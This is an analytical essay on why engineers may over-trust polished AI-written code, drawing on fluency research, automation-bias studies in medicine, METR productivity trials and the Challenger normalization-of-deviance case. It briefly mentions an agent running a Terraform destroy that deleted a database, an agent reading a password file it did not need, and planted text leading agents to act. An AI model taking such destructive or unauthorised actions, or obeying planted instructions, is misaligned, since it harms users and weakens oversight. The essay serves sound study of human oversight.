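A reviewer reading an agent's first pull request hasn't had time to become complacent or habituated, but may still check it too lightly because it looks professional. LLMs usually write tidy code and explain it fluently, whether or not the code works. In Sonar's survey, 61% of developers agreed that AI code often looks correct but isn't reliable. Developers who know this could still be misled by polish, either because text that is easy to read feels true or because tidy work used to be a good sign of a careful author.

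### Why easy reading can feel like truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which someone reads or understands something, and people can mistake it for a sign that the thing is true. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in colours that stood out clearly and others in colours that were harder to read. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but not the harder-to-read ones.

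Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh found something similar with rhyme in *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly* (2000). People rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as more accurate than a version that ended in "unmasks". The difference shrank when the researchers warned people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning, so a warning may also help people who review AI code.

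These experiments measured belief, and people can find a claim more believable without examining it less closely. In the best-known study of effort, *Overcoming Intuition* (2007), Adam Alter and colleagues found that students solved more trick maths problems when the font was hard to read, apparently because the difficulty made them think harder. But Andrew Meyer and colleagues later pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect (*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, 2015). The evidence that fluency makes people less careful is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it makes claims more believable.

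Code reviewers also have more evidence to judge by than Reber and Schwarz's participants, who probably didn't know where Osorno was. An engineer can run the code and may know the project well. Fluency probably matters most when the engineer is too rushed to run the code or can't follow it.

### Why polish used to be a good sign

Even a reviewer who isn't swayed by fluency could misjudge AI code. People who choose clear names and write helpful descriptions have often been careful with the logic too, so reviewers had some reason to relax a little when they saw tidy work. Tidiness is not good evidence of careful logic in an LLM's code, because producing it takes almost no effort. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites studies of AI-assisted writing in which language models improved grammar and fluency but sometimes reduced depth or originality.

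An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 20% of changes are defective, whether a person or an LLM writes them. Suppose also that 80% of sound changes and 20% of defective ones are polished when a person writes them, compared with 95% of both when an LLM does. The table shows what a reviewer would find in 1,000 changes of each kind.

| | Written by people | Written by an LLM |
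|---|---|---|
| Polished and sound | 640 | 760 |
| Polished but defective | 40 | 190 |
| Untidy but sound | 160 | 40 |
| Untidy and defective | 160 | 10 |
| Share of polished changes that are defective | 5.9% | 20% |

Polish lowers the chance of a defect from 20% to about 6% in code written by people, but leaves it at 20% in code written by the LLM. A reviewer who learned from human code and still assumes 6% for polished LLM code underestimates the risk by a factor of more than three.

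The old habit of trusting tidy code is even more harmful if it determines which changes get a close look. Suppose a busy reviewer reads only the untidy changes carefully. With human code, the reviewer reads 320 changes, including 160 of the 200 defective ones. With the LLM's code, the reviewer reads 50 changes, including only 10 of the 200 defective ones, and the other 190 don't get a careful read.

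These results assume that the LLM's code is defective as often as people's. If only 6% of its changes were defective, the reviewer's old estimate would happen to be about right. Polish might also still be weak evidence of quality. If the LLM polished 85% of its defective changes rather than 95%, about 18% of its polished changes would be defective, still three times what the reviewer expects.

Reviewers often can't tell who wrote a change. If half of the changes in a queue come from people and half from the LLM, 14% of the polished ones are defective. Careful human authors are also worse off, because their tidy work no longer distinguishes them.

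### Readable code and helpful comments

The closest experiments on programmers predate today's LLMs. In 2017, Alarcon, a researcher at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, published two studies in which programmers judged whether they would trust code that someone else had written. Professional programmers trusted code more when it was readable, and also when it came from a better source. This fits the fluency experiments, although it is also sensible to want readable code if you may have to maintain it.

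The results on time don't fit the idea that people skim polished code. *Would You Fix This Code for Me?* (Alarcon, Walter and colleagues, 2020) reports that programmers in the earlier work spent less time on code when the researchers made it less readable and its source less reputable. They seem to have given up on that code quickly. In the second of the 2017 studies, neither readability nor source had a significant overall effect on time.

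Alarcon and colleagues explain such results with a theory in which people stop examining something once they are as confident as they want to be. A reviewer can quickly become confident enough to accept tidy code or to reject messy code, so researchers can't tell from review time whether polish made the reviewer less careful. They would have to count the bugs that reviewers missed, which the earlier experiments couldn't do because the code worked.

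*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) tested explanatory comments, a common form of polish in AI code. It analysed responses from 173 programmers recruited through an online research platform. Each programmer first tried to solve a JavaScript puzzle alone, then received a ChatGPT solution with or without comments. The programmers knew an AI had written it and could use as much of it as they liked. The researchers then measured how closely each person's final code matched the AI's, excluding comments.

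Programmers adopted more of the AI's code when it came with comments (coefficient 0.336, p = 0.027). If the similarity score used to measure adoption has a standard deviation of 1, as such scores usually do, the difference is about a third of a standard deviation. Expertise, which combined experience, JavaScript skill and familiarity with the topic, had no detectable effect on how much code people adopted or on how much comments influenced them.

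Li and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that comments increase adoption regardless of expertise. For programmers one standard deviation above the average in expertise, the results are compatible with anything from almost no effect to nearly twice the average effect. The sample also included few veterans. Only 46% of participants were IT professionals, and half had three years of programming experience or less.

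Adopting more of the code was a good decision in this experiment because every AI solution was correct. The comments may simply have helped people understand it. Li and colleagues cite a study by Kolodziej in which comments helped people understand code faster and more accurately. They also cite Börstler and Paech, who found that even poor comments made code seem more readable, which is closer to the mistake that fluency can cause. Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the commented and uncommented solutions separately, so the code itself may also have differed.

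In the study's pilot tests with five professional developers, many participants copied the AI's solution without fully understanding the question when they didn't have to attempt the puzzle first. This may be more worrying than the main result. It suggests that a complete answer can discourage people from thinking about the problem, whether or not it includes comments.

Alarcon and colleagues found that comments at the top of code had no significant effect on programmers' trust. They gave 51 programmers, who had eight years' experience on average, repairs made either by a person or by an automatic tool called GenProg. The programmers trusted the human repairs more, but that may be because those repairs looked more sensible.

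Singh and colleagues found that developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. A simple theory of fluency, in which difficulty makes people suspicious, would predict the opposite. Singh and colleagues had expected reviewers of complex code to rely more on quick judgments and on whatever suggestion was available. If that is right, polish could be most dangerous when the code is hard to follow, because a reviewer who gives up on the code still has a clear summary to read. Their experiment didn't vary polish, so this remains a guess.

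### Confident, long and well-explained answers

Most experiments on the style of LLM output have tested answers to questions rather than code. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which people found fluent, well-structured answers more trustworthy whether or not they were accurate. They also trusted answers with references more, even when the references were invented or irrelevant. Their trust typically fell once they checked the references.

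*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an experiment that varied the wording and length of LLMs' explanations. Participants were least confident in an answer when the explanation included words like "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the LLM sounded certain. Relying on an LLM's stated confidence would be reasonable if it matched the LLM's accuracy. Longer explanations also made participants more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

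Whether an explanation gives both sides may also matter. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures "false trust", the share of the answers a person accepts as correct that are wrong. Someone who accepts 50 answers, 15 of them wrong, has a false trust rate of 30%. This corresponds to the share of polished changes that are defective in the invented example. Participants accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was very high when the explanation gave only points for the answer, and lowest when it gave points for and against. An agent's summary of its own pull request can easily be one-sided too, since it describes what the change is supposed to do.

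Other experiments found little or no effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that how well people's confidence matched their accuracy varied substantially with the dataset but not with the style of the explanation. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found that adding explanations to an LLM's plans made no significant difference to trust. Participants trusted a conventional planning program far more. Their average trust rating for it rose from 5.68 to 6.27 during the study, while their rating for the LLM stayed just below 4. The researchers attribute the gap to how often each planner was correct.

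These mixed results make sense if style matters mainly when people have nothing better to judge by. Someone who has watched a planner fail doesn't need to guess its quality from its prose, and neither does a developer who runs an agent's code and sees it crash. But many serious defects don't show up in a quick run, and then the developer may have little to go on except how the code looks and what the agent wrote about it.

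Spending longer on a check doesn't necessarily make it more accurate either. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) describes an experiment in which people checked factual claims with various kinds of help. The time they took had almost no relationship with their accuracy (a correlation of 0.099). People who had help were also overconfident when they were wrong, with their confidence averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. But those who read an LLM's explanation were less confident than those who read retrieved passages, so fluent AI prose wasn't uniquely persuasive.

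Explanations can mislead people even when they aren't written in fluent prose. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of older AI systems that explained their predictions with charts. It cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more wrong recommendations without improving the joint performance of the person and the AI. In another study it cites, by Shymanski and colleagues, people found empty explanations as satisfying as useful ones. Some of what looks like an effect of good writing may therefore come from the mere presence of an explanation.

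None of these experiments closely matches an experienced engineer reviewing an agent's code. Confident wording and extra length change what an explanation says as well as how easily it reads. An experiment on fluency alone would give experienced reviewers tidy and untidy versions of the same code, with the same bug, and count how many caught it in each version.

### Reviewers who distrust polish

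Many reviewers say they no longer find polish reassuring when they know an AI wrote the code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners how much they initially trust the code in a pull request. For human pull requests, 52.7% said their trust was high or very high, compared with 15.5% for AI ones. Most respondents (64.9%) trusted AI code less than human code, while 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted AI code more.

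Respondents also described relying less on the written explanation. When they ranked eight review activities by how much time they spend on them, working out the intent from the description fell from an average rank of 2.98 for human code to 4.01 for AI code, while running the code rose from 5.98 to 4.91. For complicated logic, 20.5% said they would rewrite some of an AI's code to check it, compared with 11.1% for a person's code. These responses are roughly right if an LLM writes a good description whether or not the code works.

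When asked what makes AI pull requests harder to approve, 158 of the 225 people who answered said they were harder, and 46 of those mentioned code that looks right but is wrong. Sixty-four people complained that the AI didn't know the project. Tidy code can hide that problem too, since a readable function can still break an unwritten rule. Twenty-five people complained of weak or misleading tests and explanations. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Some practitioners elsewhere also complain that polished code is harder to review, which suggests that it doesn't simply put them at ease.

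Like the survey's other results, these may overstate the difference, and a suspicious reviewer can still miss the bug. But the answers are evidence against the idea that professionals generally trust an LLM's output because it looks polished.

Reviewers seem to be looking for other signs of care. For AI pull requests, 35.6% wanted a summary of which parts were AI-generated and which were edited by hand, compared with 11.7% for human ones. Similarly, 33.9% wanted a statement that the submitter can explain and maintain the change, compared with 16.3% for human ones. An LLM can write that statement as easily as a comment, so a reviewer may need to ask the submitter about the code to check whether it is true.

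## Does expertise protect against over-trust, or add to it?

Experienced engineers may be safer with AI tools because years of reviewing code have taught them where to look for bugs, so they recognise more of the errors in an agent's work, even when it looks tidy. Or they may be in more danger, because they trust themselves to notice trouble and so look less often. Alexey Grigorev's lost database fits the second view. He teaches Terraform and knew exactly what `destroy` does, but he let an agent run it without checking what it would delete.

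Both predictions can be true of the same person, because catching an error requires both looking at the work and recognising what is wrong with it. Suppose a senior engineer spots 80% of the faults in code she reads, but reads only half of what her agent writes. A junior colleague reads everything but spots only 50% of the faults. If the faults are spread evenly through the code, she catches 40% of them and he catches 50%. She would have to read more than five-eighths of the code to catch more than he does.

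If researchers make everyone examine the same work and the experts catch more planted errors, that only supports the claim that experts are better at recognising errors. Evidence that expertise adds to over-trust would have to come from people who decide for themselves what to check, and show that experts skip more and miss more faults in total as a result. Most of the careful experiments involve doctors, and nearly all of them require every participant to examine the work.

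### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others.

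According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The course evidently didn't fully protect them from over-trust, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. The main results also don't separate experienced doctors from newly qualified ones.

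The best-known comparison by experience is older and did not involve an LLM. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often each experience group chose the correct grade.

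| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when it was wrong. When it was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the mammograms. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that this group averaged more than 15 years' experience, and quotes Dratsch as surprised that the false suggestions affected them at all.

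Five people are too few for a precise estimate, and the setting was artificial. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not to a tool in use. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so we don't know how each group would have graded the same 12 unaided. The veterans might have been better at grading those 12 anyway.

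A Swedish study with a similar design does have that comparison. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 primary care doctors and medical students looked at 21 photographs of children's eardrums. They diagnosed all 21 alone, then again with advice from a fictitious AI that was wrong about three. The table gives their accuracy on those three.

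| Clinical experience | Alone | With wrong advice | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students (73 people) | 35% | 17% | 18 points |
| 5 years or less (78) | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| 6–10 years (74) | 42% | 27% | 15 points |
| 11 years or more (34) | 56% | 36% | 20 points |

The most experienced doctors scored highest when the AI gave wrong advice, but they also scored highest without it, and the wrong advice lowered their score by at least as many points as anyone else's. Hedman and colleagues conclude that the AI misled less experienced doctors more often, which is true if you count only the images that a doctor first diagnosed correctly and the AI then got wrong. The ratios they report imply that the most experienced doctors switched to the AI's wrong answer in roughly 47% of those cases, and the least experienced in roughly 55%. With three images and 34 doctors in the most experienced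 group, that gap could easily be chance. The most experienced doctors seem to have done better mostly because they knew more about eardrums, and only slightly, if at all, because they were more sceptical of the AI.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, took medical knowledge out of the task. They asked 105 doctors, with an average of 13 years' experience, to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented drug for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly sorted the patients by whether they were highly sensitive to the drug. The labels meant nothing, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

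The doctors saw whether each patient recovered, but most did not realize that the drug was equally effective for both groups. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest, when the right answer was 50 for both. Because they had given the drug to 89% of the first group and only 56% of the second, they saw fewer recoveries among the patients they already expected to do badly, which made the false label look true. The same researchers had earlier found this pattern among ordinary internet users. Being a doctor doesn't seem to protect against wrong labels in general, but it probably helps when the doctor knows something about the case that contradicts the AI.

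Resisting an AI can also be a mistake. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, ear specialists and trainees worked with a real AI system. When professors initially disagreed with it, they accepted its recommendation in 50 of 76 cases (65.8%), compared with 84.0% for senior residents and 79.7% for junior residents. The professors' greater independence led them to miss some correct diagnoses. Their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the AI's recommendation. Across all clinicians, the final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted it.

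Experts sometimes accept wrong advice even when they check it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors answers from an LLM and the passages it cited from guidelines and textbooks. Twenty had finished their specialist training at least ten years earlier. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and doctors at every level of experience improved.

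In 48 decisions, though, the doctor was right at first and the LLM was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the cited passages supported the LLM, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. The doctors in the second group had read the evidence but misjudged it, perhaps because the passage was about the right disease but didn't settle the question.

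Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the good and bad citations at random, so the cause may partly run the other way. A doctor who was already wavering might have been readier to see support in the passage. But the result suggests that expertise offers limited protection when the AI also chooses the evidence. An engineer who checks an agent's claim only against the documentation the agent quotes is in a similar position.

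### Experienced developers who misjudged the benefit

The medical studies suggest that experts recognise more errors. A small experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests the same for code, as advanced Python programmers fixed far more of the hidden defects than beginners did. None of these studies tests whether experts check less. The closest evidence in the medical studies is that Dratsch's radiologists read mammograms faster as the session went on, but inexperienced readers sped up too, and all of them may just have been getting used to the software.

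Evidence about experienced engineers often comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. For its best-known trial, on how much time AI saves, Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Each developer listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, and when AI was allowed they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models.

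The developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the time the tasks took, both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59). But they misjudged how AI affected those times, and dozens of hours of using the tools didn't correct the error.

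The developers overrated the AI tool's benefit, but the trial doesn't show that they were careless about risk. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. In the recorded sessions, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Their pull requests were of similar quality with and without AI.

The mistake still matters for risk, because how much risk people accept depends partly on what they expect to gain. An engineer who thinks an agent saves her a day a week may give it a production login she would refuse a tool that saved her nothing. If the saving is imaginary, she has taken the risk for no benefit. The trial also weakens the assumption that experienced people will notice from daily use when a tool is working badly. A slow rise in bugs might be as hard to notice as a 19% loss of time, though Becker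 and colleagues didn't test that.

The trial had no novices, so it could not test whether experts misjudge AI more than novices do. Outside specialists made worse predictions than the developers. Economists predicted that AI would cut completion time by 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. Knowing the projects may have made the developers a little more realistic, but they still wrongly expected AI to save time.

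The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR (2026) reported in February on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers. The ten who had also taken part in the first experiment took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, although both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the keenest AI users didn't want to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI.

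Developers who say that AI speeds them up may therefore now be right, but it is less clear whether they still overestimate by how much. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. They had been programming for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only seven months.

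METR suspects that many of the answers are too high. It examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from only two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their guesses, perhaps by too much. If that is right, seeing the error measured may do more to correct it than additional years of programming experience.

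### Experts in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers experts and novices doing their ordinary work. It analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner, and an accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert.

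Experts handed Claude more work per prompt. In a typical novice session, each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in an expert session. Some of that gap reflects the kind of work experts do. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the expertise scale went with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, while the unadjusted number more than doubles.

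Experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" if the model judged that the user had got what they wanted and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or committed code. Novices reached that standard in 15% of sessions, while users at intermediate level or above did so in 28% to 33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached it 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

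Experts let the agent do more between prompts, and they get better results. These findings seem to fit both predictions, but twelve actions in a row don't show that nobody was watching. A precise request gives the agent more to do before it needs another request, and an expert may read everything it did before typing again.

The success figures aren't much help with over-trust either. The model rated expertise partly by what the user asked Claude to verify and by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. People who check carefully were therefore more likely to count as experts, so we can't use the ratings to find out whether experts check more. A session can also end with passing tests and a commit even though the code contains a security hole or the agent has read a password file it didn't need to open.

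In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%, so a coding background made little difference by this measure. It might make much more difference to faults that the tests don't cover, which Anthropic had no way to count. A lawyer who builds a script to search contracts, for example, may have no idea that such faults are possible.

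### Confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself

An expert who stops checking an AI's work could be confident in the AI, in their own ability to step in if something goes wrong, or both. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University tried to separate confidence in the AI from confidence in oneself. They surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least weekly and collected 936 examples of tasks the workers had used it for. People reported less critical thinking about a task when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do it, and more when they were more confident in their own.

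That counts against the simplest pessimistic prediction, that skilled people feel sure of themselves and so stop checking. But the survey relies on self-reports, and people who feel competent may also be more likely to describe their work as critical thinking. Khojah and colleagues found through eye-tracking that what people say about their checking can differ from what they do.

The prediction that experts check less depends on their confidence that they would notice a fault in someone else's function at a glance, which is different from confidence that they could write the function themselves.

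Sonar's survey does not show whether the most experienced developers check less than others. Heavy users of Claude Code turn on auto-approve more often, but that reflects practice with the tool, not skill in the work. There is fair evidence that experts recognise more errors, but only scattered hints that they look for them less often. To settle the question, researchers could plant faults in the work of real coding agents, let engineers of different skill levels choose what to read, and record what they opened and which faults they missed.

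### Engineers who have stopped reading every line

Some respected engineers say they review AI-written code less than they used to. One is Simon Willison, who co-created the web framework Django and has a widely read blog on programming with AI. As coding agents have become more reliable, he writes, "I'm not reviewing every line of code that they write anymore", even for production. He feels guilty about this and asks himself whether it is responsible.

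His explanation is that some jobs won't have any problems to spot. For example, he is sure that Claude Code will correctly write the code, tests and documentation for a small piece of a web service that runs a database query and returns the results. The gloomy prediction would lead us to expect him to say instead that he could spot a problem if there were one.

It takes experience to know which jobs are that routine, so Willison may be using his expertise to decide what he can safely leave unread. That would change the result in the invented example of the two engineers. If the senior engineer reads the riskier half of the code, and that half contains 80% of the faults, she catches 64% of all the faults instead of 40%, and does better than the colleague who reads everything. But nobody can tell from Willison's account whether he chooses well, because he would learn of a fault in code he hasn't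 read only if something broke.

Willison also says it helps to remember managing engineers at larger organisations, where his team depended on software that other teams built. Few managers read all of that code either. If this comparison is right, he is holding the agent to the same standard as another team, which is lower than the standard he used to apply to the agent. The comparison favours the agent in one respect, because another team has people who answer for their code when it fails.

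This testimony comes from one unusually skilled early adopter, so it can't show how common the habit is among experienced engineers. It does show that someone can know the risks well, feel uneasy about them and still read less of the code. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation in his case, since he has discussed the problem publicly. In a 2026 note on his blog, he writes that the key skill in using coding agents is to instruct them and then verify the result with confidence, and that reading every line is only one way to do that.

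Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, seems to take a stricter view. He argues that teams should hold production code written by Claude to a higher standard than code written by people, in a remark Willison (2026) quoted in September. Anthropic sells the tool, so it gains if customers believe its own engineers use it carefully. The safeguards Cherny lists include extensive tests, automated code and security reviews, and programs that feed the software unusual inputs every day. He doesn't mention a person reading each line, so he and Willison may disagree less than it first appears.

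## How do colleagues, vendors and employers make less checking normal?

Simon Willison feels guilty about no longer reading every line his coding agents write, but engineers who hear about it may conclude that they don't need to read every line either. How much an engineer checks depends partly on what colleagues do, the tool's default settings, and what the employer rewards. Companies and journalists have documented many of these settings and policies, but hardly anyone has measured how they affect checking.

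### Copying colleagues

Social proof means treating what other people do as evidence that it is right or safe. This is often reasonable. If a new engineer's ten colleagues have each let an agent run unattended for a year without losing anything, the new engineer has some evidence about the risk. But if nine of them turned on auto-approve last week because the tenth had done so, their behaviour adds little evidence beyond one person's experience.

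People can only copy what they see, and they may not see a colleague's checks. Suppose a senior engineer runs an agent's code on her own machine, then opens the pull request and approves it after four minutes. Her teammates see only the quick approval, and a junior engineer who imitates her may approve changes in four minutes without running anything. Similarly, staff who hear that an executive uses an unapproved AI tool may follow that example without knowing what data the executive kept out of it.

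Some employees have built leaderboards that show who uses AI most, without showing who checks its work. According to Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site that draws on American press reports, a Meta employee built one called Claudeonomics. It covered more than 85,000 staff and listed the 250 who had used the most tokens, the fragments of text that an LLM reads and writes. The top user had used about 281 billion in 30 days. The leaderboard closed two days after news of it got out. Amazon shut a similar unofficial leaderboard, Kirorank, in May 2026. According to Osmonbekov's *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (2026), employees had reportedly been running agents on meaningless tasks to climb it.

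There is little direct evidence that social proof makes engineers check less. Even in the experiment at Microsoft, where nearly everyone used AI, reviewers weren't more lenient towards AI-assisted code. Workplaces can, however, get used to strange practices. Luu's *Normalization of deviance* describes some that everyone at a company considers normal and that horrify outsiders. One otherwise excellent employer lost perhaps half of its new hires within a year. The essay takes its title from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger with a fault it had known about for years.

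### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Normalization of deviance occurs when a group comes to accept breaches of its own safety rules because earlier breaches did no visible harm. Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* describes it as "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

NASA assembled the shuttle's booster rockets from segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside, with the second ring as a backup. The Rogers Commission's official *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that neither NASA nor its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

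In a 1977 test, pressure made the joint open slightly when the designers had expected it to close. A NASA engineer called leaving the design as it was "unacceptable", but Thiokol didn't think the movement would cause significant problems, and the design wasn't changed. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the rings, but the shuttle landed safely.

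By December 1982, NASA's managers had accepted that the second ring might not seal if the first one failed. They reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning it had no dependable backup and its failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's written rules required such a system to be able to survive a failure. In March 1983, about a week before the next launch, NASA waived that requirement for the joint. Several of the managers involved still believed the second ring would work in nearly all cases.

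More damage appeared on a flight in February 1984. Thiokol had calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and laboratory tests showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Based on this 0.005-inch margin, NASA decided that the damage was no reason to stop flying.

In January 1985, after the shuttle had sat on the launch pad for three unusually cold nights, gas got past the first of two rings sealing a joint and reached the second. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) calls this a sign that the joint had nearly failed. But the engineers concluded that the damage to the first ring was within past experience, that the second ring was unharmed, and that such cold was unlikely to return. The Board compares NASA's record of past damage to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit each larger deviation. NASA had come to treat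 damage that should have been a warning as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted. Vaughan wrote most of the chapter this account comes from, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, they struggled to persuade NASA because they had previously used the same data to support launches, and because gas had also leaked past an O-ring seal on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers overruled them. The shuttle lifted off at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

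Vaughan chose the case because she expected to find misconduct, but after studying the records she concluded that the apparent violations were "completely in accordance with NASA rules". The waiver, for example, was a formal procedure. Through a series of documented decisions that each seemed sensible, NASA's staff had changed what counted as safe, without thinking they were ignoring safety. Vaughan also blamed schedule and budget pressure, and the loss of detail as information moved up the hierarchy.

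### Does the comparison fit AI tools?

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that companies using AI are repeating this pattern. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes the central passage. Rehberger argues that LLM output should be treated as untrusted because LLMs don't consistently follow instructions, especially if an attacker has planted text for them to read. Yet more and more systems let that output trigger actions with serious consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security and lower their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time".

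Rehberger is right that a lack of past attacks doesn't make an agent safe. An agent that has read a thousand harmless web pages may still obey the first malicious one. But the quoted passage contains no measurements showing that companies are relaxing their safeguards. The Challenger disaster is also an imperfect analogy for what companies are doing.

NASA had written requirements and needed a waiver to fly without meeting them. Many teams gave coding agents access to their machines before anyone had written a rule about it. Those teams had no standard for agents to drift from, so whatever the first users did became the custom. This is worse than NASA's case in one respect, because a developer who turns on auto-approve where no rule exists doesn't have to sign a waiver or give reasons that others could question later.

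Other rules did exist, such as least privilege and review by a second person. Vaughan's account fits well when a team requires a colleague to approve every change but gradually starts letting an agent's changes through without approval. Schneier applied her idea to computer security years before coding agents, in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (2016). He writes that people "believe they know better and deliberately ignore procedure", which is closer to the misconduct that Vaughan expected than to what she found.

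NASA also knew more about its near misses than developers who merge unread code do. After most flights, it recovered the boosters, took them apart and measured the damage. When unread code happens to work, the developer doesn't find out how close it came to failing. A software team could therefore move further from its own standards than NASA did without seeing any damage it had to explain away.

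On the other hand, software teams can build up far more experience than NASA had with the shuttle. Challenger's last launch was the programme's 25th. Even if one launch in 20 ended in disaster on average, NASA would have had a 29% chance of 24 successes in a row. A team whose agent has run 10,000 commands without serious damage can be confident that the rate for commands like those is well below one in 1,000. But a long record is only good evidence about the next trial if that trial resembles the earlier ones. Challenger's last launch was colder than any before it, and Summer Yue's real inbox was much bigger than the one she had tested her agent on.

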